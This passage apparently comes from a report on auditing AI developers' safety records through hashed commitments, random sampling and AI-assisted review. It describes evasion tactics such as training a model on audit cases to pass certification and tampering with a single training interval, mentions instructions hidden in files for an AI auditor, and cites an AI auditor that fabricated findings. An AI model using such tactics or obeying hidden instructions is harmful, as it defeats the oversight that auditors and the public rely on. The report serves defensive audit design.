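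Repeated cryptographic proofs can also leak confidential information. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, because the proofs are not zero-knowledge. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment to a model supports at most 688,127 batches of proofs. An auditor could likewise track which fields it has opened and agree with the developer how many times a year it may open the most sensitive ones.

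Exposure also grows with the number of auditors. If auditors from three jurisdictions each drew their own sample of 300, they would together open about 880 different records, and the chance of exposing at least one of 20 sensitive records would rise to 78 percent. Sharing one sample would keep that chance at 40 percent, but the auditors would be less likely to find failing records. If the file contained five failing records, a single shared sample would include at least one of them about 12 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for three separate samples.

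## Judging the opened records and stating the result

After the hypothetical developer opens 300 of its 12,000 records, the auditor has to decide which of the 300 fail and what that implies about the 11,700 that stay closed. The sample arithmetic is exact, but the count of failures it uses depends partly on people's judgment.

### From the hash to the decision

Suppose the draw selects record 45, in which three managers approved the release of a new model version on March 3. The examination would take these steps:

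1. Check that the text is the committed one. A program hashes the record with its salt, follows the 14 neighboring hashes up to the quarterly root, and repeats the check against the root from the evening of March 3.
2. Check the required fields and dates. The approval must name the managers, the model version, the reports they relied on and any conditions. The developer must have committed those reports before the approval, and the approval before the release.
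3. Compare the record with outside evidence, such as the public release date or an outside evaluator's invoice. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors may also need to interview staff about poorly documented matters.
4. Repeat the evaluation where possible. Nobody can rerun the approval itself, but the auditor can rerun some of the tests it relied on.
5. Judge whether the decision followed the developer's own rules. The approval contains the hash of the safety framework in force on March 3, so the examiner can be sure of reading the right version.

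A program can check the hashes, fields and dates of all 300 records in seconds. Other people, who never handle the hashes, should then read the records. If the auditor mixes in mock records to measure the recognition rate, these readers cannot tell that the mock records were not committed under the root.

A repeated evaluation rarely gives exactly the same score, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model refuses 96 percent of harmful requests on average, the refusal rates in two runs of 500 requests will differ by more than 2.4 percentage points at most about one time in twenty. The auditor should set the tolerated difference before the rerun. An auditor may be able to repeat a test without obtaining the model by running it inside an enclave, as the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues does with safety benchmarks.

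The examiner judges whether the managers' decision followed the framework, not whether it was wise. If the framework requires passing reports in three risk areas and the approval cites only two, the record fails. If the framework requires "adequate" safeguards, two examiners should read the evidence separately and write down their reasons before comparing verdicts.

### Mismatches, gaps and breaches

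| Kind of failure | What the examiner finds | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | The record and its proof do not lead to the published root | A program saved a number in a different format |
| Missing record | The developer cannot produce the record or its salt | A disk failed |
| Refusal | The developer has the record but will not open it | The record describes a dangerous procedure |
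| Late entry | The developer committed the record after the deadline | An outage delayed that evening's root |
| Substantive breach | The record is genuine and shows that staff broke a rule | They misread the rule |

All of these count as failures, but the audit report should list them separately because they need different remedies. Clerical lapses have their own count and tolerance.

Missing and refused records have to count as failures because the developer may know what they contain and the auditor does not. Suppose 120 of the 12,000 records fail, and a sample of 300 contains about three of them. If the auditor replaced every record reported lost, the developer could report those three lost, along with any failing replacements, until the auditor had 300 clean records, and the detection probability would be zero. Leaving the three out of the count is hardly better, since 297 clean records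 support almost the same upper limit as 300. Counting them as failures gives the same total as if the developer had opened them. A developer with a good reason to withhold a passage can ask for the agreed neutral reader, so it doesn't need to refuse outright.

Counting missing records as failing penalizes a developer who is careless but honest. OpenAI did not preserve about 10 percent of its agents' activity logs from the Hugging Face incident, and at that rate about 30 of the 300 sampled records would be missing. The auditor can give one figure that counts missing records as failing and another that covers only the records people examined, but should base the conclusion on the less favorable figure.

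### Fault or intent

A hash mismatch proves that something differs from what the developer committed, but not who changed it or why. Software can resolve many innocent mismatches by hashing likely variants of the record, such as 0.50 instead of 0.5, different line endings or the salt of a neighboring record. If a variant or an old backup reproduces the committed hash, the developer has proved what the original was, and the examiner judges that text.

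If some records still have no match by the deadline, the pattern of mismatches may help show whether they were accidental. About 15 of the 300 sampled records would be approvals or dangerous-capability reports, and the rest would be routine runs. If exactly two records fail to match, and accidents are equally likely to affect any record, the chance that both are among those 15 is about 1 in 430. Honest mistakes in copying scores should make a model look worse about as often as they make it look better, so the chance that eight such mistakes would all make it look better is about 1 in 256.

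Neither calculation proves intent, because the results could have innocent causes. Approvals may pass through different software from routine runs, and staff may double-check only the disappointing scores. The auditor should call a failure deliberate only if there is further evidence, such as an access log or a witness, but should count the failure either way. If counting it required proof of intent, a developer could pass off every altered record as a software fault.

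### Records that a computer can recheck

Disputes are easier to resolve when the auditor can recompute the record. Researchers have tested this on AI workloads, where the main difficulty is that hardware gives slightly different results from one run to the next, even when no one has cheated.

*IMMACULATE* checks whether a provider is running the language model it advertises. The provider publishes a hash of the model and, with each answer, a commitment to the scores it used to choose each word. The auditor poses as a customer until it has the answer, so the provider cannot treat audited requests differently. The provider must then prove how far its scores are from those of a full-precision run of the committed model. In tests on Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017 percent of words when the provider was honest. The share rose to 1.7 percent when the provider used lower numerical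 precision than promised, and to 11 percent when it substituted a much smaller model.

*OVIG* applies random checks to outsourced training. The provider divides the run into intervals and commits to the state of the model at each boundary. A committee then reruns randomly selected intervals from their committed starting states. For each one, it compares the gradients (the numbers that determine how training adjusts a model) at its own end point with those at the provider's committed end point. It rejects the interval if the difference exceeds a limit set beforehand from honest runs on several kinds of chips.

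| | *IMMACULATE* | *OVIG* |
|---|---|---|
| Share checked | About 3,000 requests a day, under 1 in 100,000 | 5% of intervals in one practical setting |
| Detection when a dishonest item is checked | 1.3–10% for reduced precision, 42–99% for a substituted model | 100% of the deviations tested |
| False alarms | None in the tests; estimated at under 1 in 100,000 requests | At most 0.43% of intervals, or 1.1% with a limit calibrated on different data |
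| Cost | Up to 1% of throughput; a proof takes 400–900 times as long as the answer | 14.3% more computing |

The low detection rates in *IMMACULATE* are enough because it assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10 percent of requests. To avoid accusing honest providers, the auditor tolerates up to three flagged requests a day. On the paper's cautious assumptions, a cheating provider has about a 35 percent chance of exceeding that limit on any one day and almost no chance of staying within it every day for a month. A provider that cheated on only one important request a day would be unlikely to be caught.

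The perfect detection in *OVIG* applies only to the intervals the committee opens. In a run of a million steps with intervals of 2,000, the committee would open 25 of the 500. In another of the paper's experiments, manipulating 100 steps was enough to make a model give one chosen wrong answer, while its overall accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An attacker who confined such tampering to one interval would have a 95 percent chance of escaping detection. Honest providers also face a risk. With a false alarm rate of 1.1 percent per interval, they would have about a 24 percent chance of at least one rejection among 25, and a single rejection costs them the payment for the job.

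These results do not apply to release approvals. Both systems compare a committed number with a recomputed one, and the difference they tolerate is set from runs on machines known to have followed the declared procedure. Nobody can rerun a meeting, and honest managers with the same reports may reach different decisions, so there is no reference answer to compare with the recorded decision. Recomputation also checks only whether a provider did what it declared, and a genuine record can contain a decision that breaks the company's rules.

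### When a passed test proves little

Dangerous-capability reports fall in between, because an auditor can rerun the test but still has to judge whether the test was good. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company can pass a cryptographically sound audit with a model that performs badly in use.

Their example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims. It sees the audit's test cases before it commits to a model, so it trains the model on the correct answers to those cases and on nearly identical cases labeled "deny". The model gets the audit cases right and denies almost everything else. In one experiment, a model certified as over 99 percent accurate on the audit data scored below 30 percent on fresh data from the same source. The company had trained the model on the data it committed, and the proof of accuracy was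 valid. Adding more copies of the audit cases to the training data can also defeat statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

They recommend testing on data that is independent of both the model and its training data, and they warn against reusing a test set once the company has learned much of it. The invented developer may have had its test questions for months. For some of the sampled reports, the auditor should rerun the test twice, once with the original questions to check the reported score and once with new questions of the same kind. If the model refuses 96 percent of the original harmful requests but only 70 percent of the new ones, the report is accurate but makes the model look safer than it is. The report would count as failing only if the developer's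 rules required unseen questions, so the rules should require them.

### Could AI reviewers read every record?

An AI reviewer could read all 12,000 records inside an enclave, and people could read the ones it flagged plus a random sample of the rest. This would help most with isolated breaches. If only one record fails, a uniform sample of 300 has a 2.5 percent chance of including it, while the AI reviewer would read it and miss the breach only by failing to recognize it.

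*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which an AI auditor examines private files and may answer an outsider's questions only with true, false, unsure or error, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. If a file does not match its hash, the audit stops. Rowstron tested the system on the software behind 21 research papers, using an emulated enclave and a commercial model outside it. When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper, the system correctly answered in all 21 cases that the code did not implement it. But 18 of the 63 answers to three more subjective questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, also changed, although those questions concerned only the code, which was the same. Answers about whether a safeguard is adequate may also be inconsistent.

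The audited company could also hide instructions in its files for the AI. Rowstron does not claim to prevent this, but the hashes preserve evidence of the attempt.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test of recognition rates, which used research papers with planted errors. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, found 71.6 percent of the errors, and six models together found 83.3 percent. Newer models probably do better. Human reviewers also miss errors. In a test on financial documents, reported in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026), they found only 44 to 61 percent, depending on the type of error.

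Subtle errors are harder to find, and a developer hiding a breach would presumably make it subtle. *Is this Citation on Point?*, a 2026 benchmark of legal citations, found that models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case. In court opinions, they caught only 36.5 to 60.6 percent of the hardest errors, which were citations to the right case but the wrong passage. Models small enough to run in an enclave with little compute may do worse. In *ReCon* (2026), the best of eight small open models reached 75 percent balanced accuracy when judging whether policies met 93 security controls, where guessing would give 50 percent.

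False alarms could overwhelm the auditor. The best system Nguyen and colleagues tested made about 16 comments per paper even on highly rated papers, and users complained mostly about false positives and nitpicking. At that rate, the invented developer's file would produce 192,000 comments. The auditor should ask whether a record breaks a listed rule, and require an exact quotation for every finding. In *EAIR* (2026), a strict report format of this kind raised the share of one AI auditor's findings with fully traceable evidence from 48.3 to 98.8 percent. A finding with traceable evidence can still be wrong, but a person can check it quickly.

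A program should also confirm that each quotation appears in the record. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find planted errors in academic papers. Across six batches of eight papers, it found 4 of the 144 planted errors and invented others, including a "telepathic squirrel". In batches of seven and three papers, it had found 18 of 30. The study could not establish whether the model had too much text to process or failed to fetch the papers, which it had to download from links. The auditor can avoid both problems by giving the reviewer the full text of one record at a time.

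What the reviewer reads matters as much as how good the reviewer is. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain in which a fault entered at one step, AI agents at each step filed reports, and an AI auditor tried to identify the faulty step. When no report had named the right step, the auditor identified it in 4.1 percent of cases from the reports and 60.3 percent from the raw documentation. Deleting only the line in which agents named a suspected step raised accuracy from the reports to 45.2 percent. But when the agents had suspected the right step, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 percent. For a safety report, the reviewer could first reach a verdict from the test runs and then compare it with the report's conclusion.

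If several models review the same record, the auditor should hide each model's verdict from the others. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) warns that AI agents reviewing each other may agree out of deference, which would look like independent agreement in the audit file. The auditor should also record the exact models and instructions used and retest them periodically, as *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends.

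People would then check the reviewer by random sampling. Suppose 120 of the 12,000 records fail, and the reviewer flags 71.6 percent of them and 1 percent of the sound ones. It would flag about 205 records, 86 of them failing, and miss 34 failing records. Reading the flagged records and a random 300 of the others would take people about 168 hours, compared with 4,000 hours for all the records. They would have a 58 percent chance of drawing at least one of the missed records. If they found none, they could say with 95 percent confidence that the reviewer had missed at most about 115 failing records, assuming they recognized every failure they read.

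*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, a 2026 study of security tools, used this kind of check on an AI judge. Two human experts independently labeled 50 randomly chosen findings, and the judge agreed with them on 48. This result supports an upper limit of about 12 percent on the judge's overall disagreement rate. A sample of 50 can therefore expose a poor reviewer, but it is too small to show that a good reviewer rarely errs.

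### What one or two failures imply

A clean sample of 300 supports an upper limit of about 1 percent on the share of the invented developer's records that fail. If the auditor finds x failures, the limit is the largest number of failing records, d, for which a sample would still contain x or fewer at least 5 percent of the time:

```
sum over k = 0, …, x of  C(d, k) × C(N − d, n − k) / C(N, n)  ≥  0.05
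```

Each term is the chance of drawing exactly k failing records. With N = 12,000 and n = 300, the results are:

| Failures found | Best estimate for the whole file | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 records | 117 records, or about 1.0% |
| 1 | 40 records | 186 records, or about 1.6% |
| 2 | 80 records | 247 records, or about 2.1% |

These limits assume that examiners recognize every failing record they open. If they recognize only half, the limits rise to about 2, 3 and 4 percent. The table also assumes a uniform sample. If the auditor samples approvals more heavily than routine runs, each stratum needs its own limit.

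### When to open more records

Before the draw, the developer and the auditor should agree on the highest limit they will accept and on what happens if the result exceeds it. For example, they might choose 2.5 percent, after allowing for a recognition rate of 80 percent.

| Failures in the first 300 | Upper limit | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | Report the result |
| 1 | 2.3% | Report the result |
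| 2 | 3.0% | Open another 300, chosen with a new random value |
| 3 or more | 3.6% or more | Report that the file missed the standard, and investigate |

These limits are higher partly because of the recognition rate and partly because the plan allows a second sample. If the auditor used ordinary 95 percent limits at both stages, the chance that the final limit was too low could rise to about 6 percent. Computing the limit at 97.5 percent confidence at each stage keeps the total risk to 5 percent or less. If the auditor finds no failures in the second 300 records, the total is 2 failures in 600, and the auditor can report a limit of about 1.5 percent. The auditor keeps the first two failures in the count regardless of any explanation the developer offers later.

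A single substantive breach should trigger a targeted investigation even if the limit is acceptable. The auditor should also open more records if the examiners recognize fewer mock failures than planned. At a recognition rate of 60 percent, one failure in 300 opened records would raise the limit to about 3 percent.

### A model audit statement

An invented statement for the developer's first quarter might read:

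> The developer committed 12,000 records for January 1 to March 31: 60 release and safeguard approvals, 540 dangerous-capability evaluation reports and 11,400 routine evaluation runs. It published the root on March 31. Two public random values from April 1 determined a uniform sample of 300 records: 2 approvals, 13 capability reports and 285 routine runs. The developer opened 299 of them on time, and all 299 matched the root. It could not produce record 7,204, a routine run, and the cause of the loss is unknown. The auditor counted that record as failing and did not replace it. Examiners found no breach in the other 299. In a test with 40 mock failing records, the examiners recognized 32, or 80 percent. If they recognize real failures at the same rate, the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that no more than 275 of the 12,000 records (2.3 percent) fail. This limit accounts for the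 possibility of a second sample, which the result did not require. The auditor repeated the tests behind 5 of the 13 capability reports, using both the original questions and fresh ones. A neutral reader examined four redacted fields on the auditor's behalf. This conclusion does not cover records that the developer never committed or false entries that agree with all the evidence examined, and it does not certify that any model is safe. The auditor read only 2 of the 60 approvals, so the sample gives little assurance about any particular release decision.

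The statement should include the number of mock records because 40 give only a rough estimate of the recognition rate. The true rate could plausibly be as low as two thirds, which would raise the limit from 2.3 to about 2.7 percent. The mock faults also need to be as well hidden as real ones, or the measured rate will be too high.
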